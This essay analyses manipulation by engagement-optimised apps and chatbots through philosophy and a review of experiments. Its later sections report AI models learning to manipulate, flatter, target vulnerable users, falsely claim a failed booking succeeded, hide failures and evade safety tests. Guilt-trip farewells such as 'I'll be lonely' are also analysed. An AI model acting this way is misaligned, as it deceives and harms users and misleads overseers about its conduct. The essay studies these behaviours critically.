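Making someone worse at acting on their reasons isn't enough for manipulation, because a blow to the head would also do that, as Renzo (2021) points out in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*. A manipulator needs the target to go on thinking. Tom Sawyer's friends are looking for something worth doing, and they decide for themselves to spend the afternoon on his chore, painting his aunt's fence, but Tom has pretended to enjoy the job so that they will.

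Renzo explains reduced rational agency by distinguishing a person's actual reasons from their apparent ones, the reasons they seem to have given what they believe. A manipulator deliberately makes the two differ. The target may then do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for a wrong reason, such as supporting an anti-discrimination policy only to impress the boss. In later work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo describes this as agency "turned against itself".

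The user at midnight doesn't fit this description very well, because their apparent reasons are correct. They know that they have work in the morning and that nobody will be lonely. If they had tried harder to act on those reasons, they would have gone to bed. Renzo mentions psychological pressure as another means of manipulation, but the 2021 paper analyses only the deceptive kind in detail.

One can extend the account by considering how guilt normally helps people notice what they owe to others. Someone who felt nothing when a friend said "I'll be lonely" would be missing a reason. The app's message triggers the same guilt when no one is lonely, and it probably works best on considerate people. The user's capacity for guilt, a useful part of their agency, then works against a decision they have already made. This is recognisably what Renzo has in mind, and it requires no false belief.

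### Using someone as a means

Renzo connects this with Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Anyone who buys bread uses the baker as a means, but not merely as a means, because the baker has their own reasons for selling it.

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher whom Renzo quotes, argues that people who don't know the real purpose of an action can't freely choose to contribute to it. This explains well what is wrong with deceiving people, but it doesn't extend to the "goodnight" example, because the user knows that the makers want longer conversations and could choose to help them by staying.

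Users can know an app's purpose without agreeing to serve it, and this user had just said goodnight. But a shop assistant who keeps giving a customer good reasons to buy after the customer has said no is only tiresome. The app's message is worse because it gives the user no reason to reconsider and gets them to stay by making it unpleasant to leave.

Kant's idea of rational agency may also be too intellectual. If respecting people meant addressing only their intellect, it would always be wrong to appeal to their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against tying the argument too closely to Kant for this reason. Renzo's version allows some appeals to feeling. When a friend says truthfully that she will be hurt if you miss her wedding, your feelings help you see what is at stake.

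Renzo also gives us reason to think that this wrong is separate from any damage to the target's mind. Suppose Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. Bianca sets out to kill Clint to save many innocent people. Now suppose instead that nobody deceives her, and she makes the same mistake because of an optical illusion. Renzo is willing to accept Sarah Buss's point that Bianca is equally capable of deciding for herself in both versions. But she is wronged only when Al deceives her. If Clint could save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, Renzo thinks he ought to choose Al, because Al misled Bianca and so owes it to her to bear the resulting harm.

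The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. Someone who manipulates you into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes you the difference in price. A guilt trip may tire a user no more than a thunderstorm would, but unlike the storm, it gives the user a complaint against somebody.

### Three kinds of loss

People who say that an app reduces its users' agency may therefore mean at least three things: that a user makes a worse decision on a particular occasion, that a capacity such as attention, self-control or trust in one's own judgement suffers a lasting decline, or that the company treats the user as a thing to be operated. A worse decision and a lasting decline both reduce rational agency in the sense defined above. Treating users as things to be operated wrongs them as rational agents, but may leave all their capacities intact.

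Sunstein similarly separates Kantian objections to manipulation, about agency and dignity, from welfarist ones, about how well people's lives go.

The claim that online technology manipulates people needs different evidence from the claim that it undermines their autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, criticise Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum for moving straight from the first claim to the second. Even if manipulative technology usually leads to a loss of autonomy, Klenk and Hancock think researchers have to test whether it does.

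Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, which reminds users of their goals and gets them to question choices they made out of convention. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon and fully endorses her new life. Klenk and Hancock consider her autonomous but think she still seems manipulated. This isn't very convincing, because the app works largely by showing Cordula reasons, so it may not be manipulative at all on Klenk's later definition. They are right, though, that facts about how a company chose a message can show that it tried to operate people, but not that anyone made worse decisions or lost self-control.

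### A worse decision

Whether a decision is worse depends on which reasons we judge it by. Gorin imagines Jacques, who believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find. They convince Jacques, who then kills himself. By his own standards, Jacques reasoned well throughout. Anyone who thinks he made a terrible mistake must appeal to reasons he had whether or not he recognised them.

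These objective reasons give the more natural verdict on Jacques, but they would also let an outsider call anybody's late night a mistake. Using people's own reasons avoids this but risks approving whatever an influence has led them to value. Graff mentions Thomas Hill's example of a wife whose upbringing has led her to willingly put her husband's wishes before her own.

In 1996, Noggle judged manipulation by the influencer's own standard so that people could tell whether they themselves were acting manipulatively. That is a sensible aim for a theory of blame, but a user's loss of rational agency can't depend on what a company believes.

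The user's own considered reasons seem the best standard for companion apps. Researchers can ask users about them, and a company can't dismiss them as somebody else's taste. By that standard, the objection to James must be that he used his cousin's good reasoning to get an inheritance.

By this standard, the user in the "goodnight" example made a worse decision if they still thought at half past twelve that they ought to be asleep. According to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, once people know about an influence, that knowledge becomes a regular part of how they decide. That may well be true of this user, but the knowledge helps only with noticing and weighing reasons. The user's mistake was failing to act on them, which Noggle calls akrasia. If the user instead changed their mind because the conversation was worth being tired for, their decision was no worse by this standard.

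An experiment could show what the message does to a group, even though a single evening will rarely show which of these happened. Researchers could ask users in the afternoon when they want to stop that night. When the users say goodnight, the app would randomly send each of them either "Sleep well" or the guilt trip. The next day, they would all say whether they were glad of any extra time. The guilt trip leads to worse decisions if the people who got it overrun their own deadlines by more than the others do and aren't glad of the extra time.

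### A lasting decline

A lasting decline in rational agency would affect decisions that have nothing to do with the app. Suppose someone stays up late with a companion app but still puts a novel down at eleven and sticks to a budget. This person has made some poor decisions about one app without becoming worse at making decisions. Graff distinguishes influence that makes even a competent person likely to fail from influence that erodes the competence itself. Graff acknowledges that the line is blurred, because people who repeatedly can't use an ability may lose it.

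Some manipulators attack a capacity directly. When Irving gaslights Tonya, he makes her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. An app could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A user who resolves every night to stop at midnight and keeps failing may reasonably conclude that they can't rely on their resolutions. Graff, following the philosopher Diana Meyers, thinks that people need self-esteem to stand by their plans when others oppose them. A user who has lost some self-esteem might find later plans harder to keep, including plans about work or friends.

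To show a decline of this kind, researchers would have to follow people for months and test them on tasks unrelated to the app. They would need a comparison group using a version without the guilt trips, since people who already have little self-control may be drawn to such apps. They would also have to check that the difference remained after people had stopped using the app and caught up on sleep, because tiredness alone could explain it.

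### Being operated

Whether a company has operated its users depends on how it chose to influence them, so most of the evidence is in the company's own records. These could show what the company trained the system to maximise, and whether users' reasons for staying or leaving affected the choice of messages. If the company kept "I'll be lonely" but would have kept "Sleep well" instead had that lengthened conversations more, users' reasons probably played no part in the choice.

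Renzo would want to know more, because he thinks manipulation requires an intention. A maid who accidentally left Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, and so misled Othello, would not have manipulated him. On this view, the records would have to show that somebody at the company meant to use guilt. They might show, for example, that staff had read the messages and kept them for their effect.

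None of this evidence is about how the message affected the user. Someone who laughs at it and goes straight to sleep has lost nothing, but the company has still tried to manipulate them.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no feature that makes actions wrong, including disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He is probably right about a host who tells a joke to distract a nervous guest from the others, since the guest would hardly mind finding out. The complaint that manipulation disrespects autonomy is much stronger when someone plays on a person's feelings to stop them doing what they have just said they want to do.

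### Manipulation that helps

Some manipulation improves people's decisions. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient who struggles to make a choice that fits her considered judgement. Her doctor gets her to make it by framing the figures, perhaps by saying that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation rather than that 10 per cent die. She decides better by her own standards than she would have alone, and Gorin says that the framing acts as a kind of proxy for her rational capacities. The improvement can also last, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that makes her better at critical self-reflection.

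Irving manipulated Tonya into leaving her abusive partner. This case is harder because what he did seems at least slightly wrong, even though it supported her own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies for those who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. They can deny that Irving did anything wrong, or say that he briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy but strengthened it overall.

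The second reply has to explain what Tonya lost in the meantime, given that she did what she had resolved to do. Renzo could say that she acted for the wrong reason, such as guilt that Irving had stirred up, rather than because her partner was abusive. Her resolve could then collapse once the guilt faded. If Irving did the same thing whenever she wavered, she might come to depend on him for her resolve, which would be a lasting decline. But even if none of this happened, she could still complain that he had operated her, because Renzo's objection also applies to manipulation for the target's own good.

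Now suppose the companion app used guilt to send people to bed. At midnight it writes, "I'll be so disappointed if you're tired tomorrow," and the user, who had meant to go to sleep, feels bad and goes. The guilt is no better founded than before, but it now supports the user's own decision. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether influence is manipulative depends on its direction, so a psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already thinks best is providing therapy, not manipulating the patient. Renzo's view suggests that the app is still operating the user. The messages are easier to accept if the user asked for them, because the user has chosen the means as well as the goal.

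### How small losses add up

One late night does the user very little harm. But if the message keeps them up for forty minutes on three nights a week, they lose 104 hours a year, in which Graff's Alice could have learned a fair amount of French. The user might still be able to make decisions at work or about money as well as ever. But on Graff's view, people who regularly spend their evenings on something other than what they had decided on are no longer in charge of that part of their lives.

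Losses can also add up across users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people say goodnight to their companions one evening, and that the guilt trip raises the share who stay for another forty minutes from 20 to 23 per cent. The message has kept 30,000 more people awake, for 20,000 hours in total. Each of them loses only a little sleep, and the total doesn't make any one person's loss more serious. But none of the 230,000 people who stayed can easily prove that they would otherwise have gone to bed, while the company can work out the total from its own test. The company has also tried to manipulate all million users, including the 770,000 who left.

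Repetition can make a loss harder to detect. Graff suggests that if Alice keeps failing to study French, she may start to question whether she wants to learn it, and eventually whether she cares about languages. Similarly, a user who has stayed up most nights for a year may give up on going to bed at midnight. If researchers asked in the afternoon when the user wanted to stop, the user might say one o'clock and keep to it. The researchers would find no worse decision, because the user's plans would have changed to match the habit. They would therefore need to ask people about their plans before they start using the app, and again whenever the plans change. Some users will have changed their plans because they found company they value more than sleep, and others because they kept breaking their resolution.

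## How optimising for engagement selects manipulative tactics

A company could cause all of these losses without anyone on its staff thinking of using guilt. Dog breeders produced the dachshund without knowing any genetics, by repeatedly breeding the dogs with the shortest legs. A company that repeatedly favours whatever keeps people online can end up with guilt trips in much the same way.

### How the selection works

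A recommender system shows items to users, records how long they stay, updates its predictions and ranks the items that kept users longer higher. It then repeats the process. Suppose a video about a rare disease frightens some viewers, who watch five more to find out whether they have it. In the data, they look the same as people who spent an hour happily learning about volcanoes, so the system shows the frightening video to more people.

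With a chatbot, the cycle changes the model that writes the replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic step for ChatGPT. The developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and adjust it so that higher-rated responses become more likely. If the ratings come from what users do, guilt can get in like this:

1. The model's replies vary, because generating text involves chance. Now and then a reply to "goodnight" contains a guilt trip, since the human writing the model learned from contains plenty of them.
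2. More users write back after those replies than after the others.
3. The training software counts those replies as successes and adjusts the model towards them.
4. The adjusted model writes more guilt trips, some of them in new variations, and users' reactions to these determine the next adjustment.

Nobody has to read any of the messages for this to work.

### Three farewell messages

Suppose a companion app tries three replies to "goodnight", each on a large random group of users. The next day, a researcher asks everyone whether they wish they had left sooner. The numbers are invented.

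| Reply | Users who stay | Average stay among them | Average extra minutes per user | Users who wish they had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well." | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 | 1% |
| "Shall we practise one interview question first?" | 20% | 30 minutes | 6 | 4% |
| "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely." | 25% | 40 minutes | 10 | 15% |

Suppose the app starts by sending the three replies equally often. After each round, it multiplies each reply's share by its average extra minutes and rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. The guilt trip makes up 59 per cent of replies after one round, 93 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. The system settles on the message that the most people regret, although the calculation doesn't use the regret figures in the last column. A company that never ran the survey wouldn't have those figures.

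Including regret in the score can change which message scores highest. For every hundred users, the guilt trip brings in 400 more minutes than the interview question and leaves 11 more people with regrets. The interview question therefore scores higher than the guilt trip if the company counts each regret as a loss of more than about 36 minutes. "Sleep well" scores highest only if each regret counts as a loss of more than about 167 minutes. So a company could give up the guilt trip without choosing the least engaging message.

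### A model of the divided user

The example assumes that the most engaging message is also the most regretted. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out when to expect engagement and value to diverge. The platform in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user consists of two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. "System 2" is reflective and looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The platform serves a sequence of items, and four quantities determine what happens:

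- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants another.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next one, before system 2 can decide whether to leave.

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 gets what it came for. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to trigger system 1. This lasts for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

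expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the net value would be negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so system 2 wants five items and gains 10 from them. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Net value to the user |
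|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. They get the same result when more moreish items are also somewhat more valuable, although engagement and net value may then rise together at first.

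Maximising engagement gives users close to the best they could get if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all the items are about equally valuable. When the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos when a single short one would have done. A platform can't tell from session length alone which of these situations it is in.

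Nothing in the model deceives the user. System 2 knows how moreish the platform is and takes this into account when deciding whether to open it, but the user still stays too long. The result of exactly zero depends on this foresight. Real users who underestimated the pull of system 1 would keep coming back even though the platform left them worse off.

A system comes close to what Pepp and colleagues call manipulative when it shows people an item because that item keeps them using the system after they want to stop. Making people want more isn't enough for manipulation, since crisps do that without manipulating anyone.

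### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if this earned it better ratings. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

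Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they were tempted by drugs or violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. A booking assistant learned to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it gave the chatbot better ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

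A model would be expected to learn to encourage bad behaviour if every user rewarded it, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version of the therapy experiment in which only 2 per cent of users did so. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged bad behaviour only in them, while treating everyone else appropriately. The background information described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when that description was removed.

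The farewell example shows why targeting increases engagement. Suppose the guilt trip irritates 90 out of 100 users, who stay for only 2 extra minutes, but keeps the other 10 for 40. The interview question keeps everyone for 6. If the app sends everyone the guilt trip, the average is 5.8 minutes, slightly less than with the question. If the app can identify the 10 users and sends the guilt trip only to them and the question to everyone else, the average rises to 9.4.

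Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. The model trained on users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored no worse than the original in standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores.

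Another remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its failures, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Such a question hides the failed booking without necessarily stating anything false. This is only one case, but it suggests that training that penalises lies while still rewarding approval may favour subtler tactics.

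Williams and colleagues decided in advance which users would reward bad behaviour. Their experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common those users are.

Later work with simulated audiences found a similar pattern. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for customers, votes and attention. On simulated social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

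It is unclear how far results like these apply to people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than human users and more eager for a relationship with the chatbot. In conversations with humans, sycophancy by the user or the model encouraged it in the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. Simulations could therefore understate the problem as well as exaggerate it.

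### Experiments with real users

Meta has run a related experiment on its own customers, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, which only about one message in a thousand does. It then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. The version trained with the most weight on the prediction got 28 per cent more hearts than the version trained with none. It also had a bubblier tone and scored lower on helpfulness and safety.

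When Han and colleagues pushed the training too far, the model began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with farewells, because users often send a heart as they close a conversation. Chai's reward model, which counted another message as a success, would have favoured replies that kept the conversation going. What a system learns to say at the end of a conversation therefore depends on exactly what the company measures. "Bye! Sending Love!" is fairly harmless, but a companion app might learn to write "I'll be lonely" for the same kind of reason.

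There is also some evidence that deployed chatbots respond to vulnerability. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models became more sycophantic when emotional context accompanied a request, and interpreted this as a way to sustain engagement. That is possible, but the models could also have learned this by imitating people, who are gentler with someone who is upset.

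### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI by itself, but the company concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

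OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

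Nothing in this account suggests that anyone wanted the model to flatter users, and OpenAI's published model guidelines explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But users' approval shaped the model during training and then contributed to the company's decision to release it. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems like this even when user tests look good, which addresses the release decision.

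The episode is weaker evidence about the first stage. OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is not known how much the ratings contributed. The ratings also measured approval rather than time spent.

### Which dark patterns need deception

If engagement favours whatever works, how many of the tactics that work depend on deceiving people? *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, lists 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots, drawn from earlier research on websites, games and other technology. It groups them into five categories by the kind of risk involved, such as loss of privacy or money. The table sorts the same patterns by what the user must not know for them to work.

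| What the pattern relies on | Patterns |
|---|---|
| A false belief (8) | Disguised data collection; "just between you and us" (false promises of confidentiality); unrealistic product presentation; misrepresenting; hallucinations; fake social proof; bait and switch; disguised ads |
| Something the user overlooks or can't easily find out (7) | Default sharing; personal information made public; address book leeching; selective framing; bad defaults; sneaky purchases; price comparison prevention |
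| Sometimes a false belief, but it can also work on someone who knows (6) | Faking capabilities; impersonation; playacting; sycophancy; emotional manipulation through hyper-personalisation; targeting users when vulnerable |
| Nothing the user has to be ignorant of (16) | Privacy Zuckering (coaxing out more information than people meant to share); coercion; safety blackmail (asking for extra data when someone is under pressure); difficult to delete; reduced friction; auto-play; infinite scroll; variable rewards; gamification; cuteness of companions; playing on emotions; confirm-shaming; pressured selling; underpowered free versions; teasers; payment to avoid negative consequences |

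Some of these placements are debatable. Hallucinations, for example, cause false beliefs without anyone intending it, and a few patterns in the last row are closer to coercion than to manipulation. Moving a handful would not change the overall result much. The patterns that need a false belief are mostly about data, product claims and money. Eleven of the 37 patterns are in the two categories closest to engagement, which cover lost autonomy and false emotional connection. None of those eleven depends entirely on a false belief, and seven need no deception.

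The report's examples make this easy to believe. Replika, a companion app, rewards users for logging in several days in a row. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers about what it could say next. After a long session, it also suggested a break in a pop-up window where "keep chatting" was a large black button and the option to leave was small, plain text. Users can see all of this, and Joshi and colleagues write that dark patterns can influence people who are fully aware that they are talking to a chatbot.

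They also say that some patterns may emerge from a model's behaviour without any designer meaning to deceive. This is plausible for sycophancy, but less so for streaks and buttons, which somebody has to design. They point out that platforms differ even in model behaviour, which suggests that companies' choices matter.

The list shows what chatbots could do, with some examples, but doesn't measure how often any of it happens. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence, for instance, that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments.

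### Whether manipulative tactics drive users away

A company that optimises for something longer-term than the user's next message might avoid these tactics out of self-interest, because people who feel manipulated may delete the app.

The model of the divided user supports this. With the numbers used earlier, content with no moreishness is worth a visit for anyone whose alternative is worth up to 3 per item. When p is 0.9, the content is worth a visit only for people whose alternative is worth no more than about 1.07. As moreishness rises, the people with the most valuable alternatives stop visiting first. A company that counted its visitors as well as their minutes would notice that moreish content was driving users away.

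*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about sycophancy in ChatGPT, and found that some had stopped using it for conversation and kept it only for practical tasks. Many suspected that OpenAI had made it agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged. People who write about the problem are probably more alert to it than most, so the study doesn't show how many other users would cut back.

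The strongest evidence for the objection comes from companies that have optimised for longer-term use. Retention rose at Pinterest, and nothing in the account of that work suggests manipulation. OpenAI's quick retreat shows that a company can decide flattery is bad for its product, even after its user tests had suggested otherwise.

But retention is hard to train on directly because, as Han and colleagues warn, very long-term signals can be difficult to predict from a model's replies. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. A company that cares about retention may therefore train on a short-term substitute, which can reward things that retention wouldn't.

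Manipulation does not necessarily reduce retention. On Chai's app, retention rose along with the length of conversations. The replies may simply have been more enjoyable, or whatever kept people chatting late at night may also have brought them back the next day. The retention figure would look the same in either case.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they do spend. In the example where p is 0.9, users want five items but consume fourteen, so the survey would reveal nine unwanted items that can't be detected from session length alone. The researchers warn against simply minimising this gap, because the easiest way to do so is to drive everyone off the platform.

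## Evidence on users' self-control and judgement

A survey can show how long people want to spend on an app, but people often don't act on what they say about their habits. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) therefore tested whether people would limit their own use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most users couldn't immediately override it.

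Of the people given the option to limit their use of apps such as Instagram a day in advance, 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept them until the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Someone who is happy with how much they use an app has no reason to do this. On average, the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

The researchers also paid some participants, again chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since using them less for a while made people want them less later.

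Habit worsens the effects of weak self-control, because an extra half hour tonight also makes the user want another tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues combined the two effects in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a fall of 31 per cent. They define a self-control problem as using something more than one would have chosen in advance, as the user who says goodnight and stays does. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people often make worse decisions about their use, judged by their own plans.

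Most participants also anticipated how much they would use the apps. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed in their model that users know how strongly a platform will hold them, which seems roughly right for these adults. Misjudging their future use can explain only a little of the 48 minutes.

The amount of use caused by self-control problems varies widely between people. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, these problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than an hour for 32 per cent. Overuse doesn't mean that people would be better off without social media. The brief puts the cost of overuse to Americans at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to them start at $50 billion.

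The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the Covid pandemic, and short videos have since become much more common. The researchers also didn't change the apps, which is a more serious limitation for the argument about engagement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of the 48 minutes are due to ranking or autoplay, and people can have self-control problems without such features, as when they eat more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues want more research that separates addictive features, which users would choose in advance not to have, from features that are simply engaging. Researchers could ask users on Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week, and then switch it on for a random half.

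### What users say they want to see

People may be content with the time they spend on a feed and still dislike what it shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

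Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. But users rated the political tweets that the ranking picked 0.18 standard deviations lower, and found them much angrier.

Twitter had already found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. So the ranking kept users there longer by showing them tweets they liked hardly any better. This is a problem for anyone who treats time spent as a measure of what people want. But it doesn't show a general conflict between engagement and considered preference, because the two clearly conflicted only over political tweets.

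Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. A company that gave people exactly what they asked for might make their feeds more pleasant but narrow the range of political views they see.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at only one point in time. It recorded the tweets the ranking selected but not how people responded, so it can't show that anyone made a worse decision. It is more relevant to whether the company was manipulating its users, since the ranking favoured political tweets that people were less likely to want.

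### Sycophantic advice

Flattery can mislead people who have excellent self-control. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is by giving 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and accounts of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that somebody was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

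The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, on a scale from 1 to 7.

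| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and said they were more likely to come back for advice. A company that trains on approval or return visits would therefore tend to reward such replies, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o. People rated a reply lower if they believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much.

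Whether these results show worse decisions depends on who was in the wrong. Strangers had at least agreed on who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real ones, and some of the people who refused to apologise may have been right. Asking the participants again a month later would have helped to show whether they still agreed with their decisions.

### Compared with what?

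In the live conversations, the critical chatbot was rather extreme, with instructions to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral version, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin (2026) objects that hardly anyone would otherwise have discussed their quarrel with a chatbot instructed to tell them they were in the wrong. Many would have talked to a friend or spouse, who might be just as likely to take their side, and others would have brooded alone. The figure of 49 per cent has a similar problem, because the people in that comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Tappin argues that studies of how chatbots affect people have to compare them with whatever they replace, and that a different comparison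 can change the finding from harm to benefit.

For example, Tappin describes an experiment on loneliness from the *Journal of Consumer Research* in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two groups that had a conversation, and didn't fall in the other two. A chatbot therefore looks useful for someone who would otherwise have watched videos, but no better for someone who would otherwise have talked to a stranger. The experiment didn't compare chatbots with an evening with friends.

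Tappin's objection is convincing against the claim that chatbots are bad for people overall, but weaker against a complaint about how a company designed its chatbot. If a doctor knowingly prescribes the worse of two drugs, the patient can complain even if either drug is better than nothing. Likewise, the right comparison for a complaint about a chatbot's design is the same product built differently, which is roughly what Cheng and colleagues tested. Their results would be more informative about real design choices if the alternative had been something a company might sell, such as a chatbot that asks how the other person saw the argument.

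### Attempts to manipulate, and success

A model may try to manipulate someone and fail, or change their mind without manipulating them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured attempts and success separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study involving 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third of them then read cards that presented one side more favourably. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. One version of the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics, while the other left this out and told it not to deceive anyone.

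A second language model searched the conversations about policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when the tested model had only been given a goal, so the tested model sometimes used these tactics without being told to.

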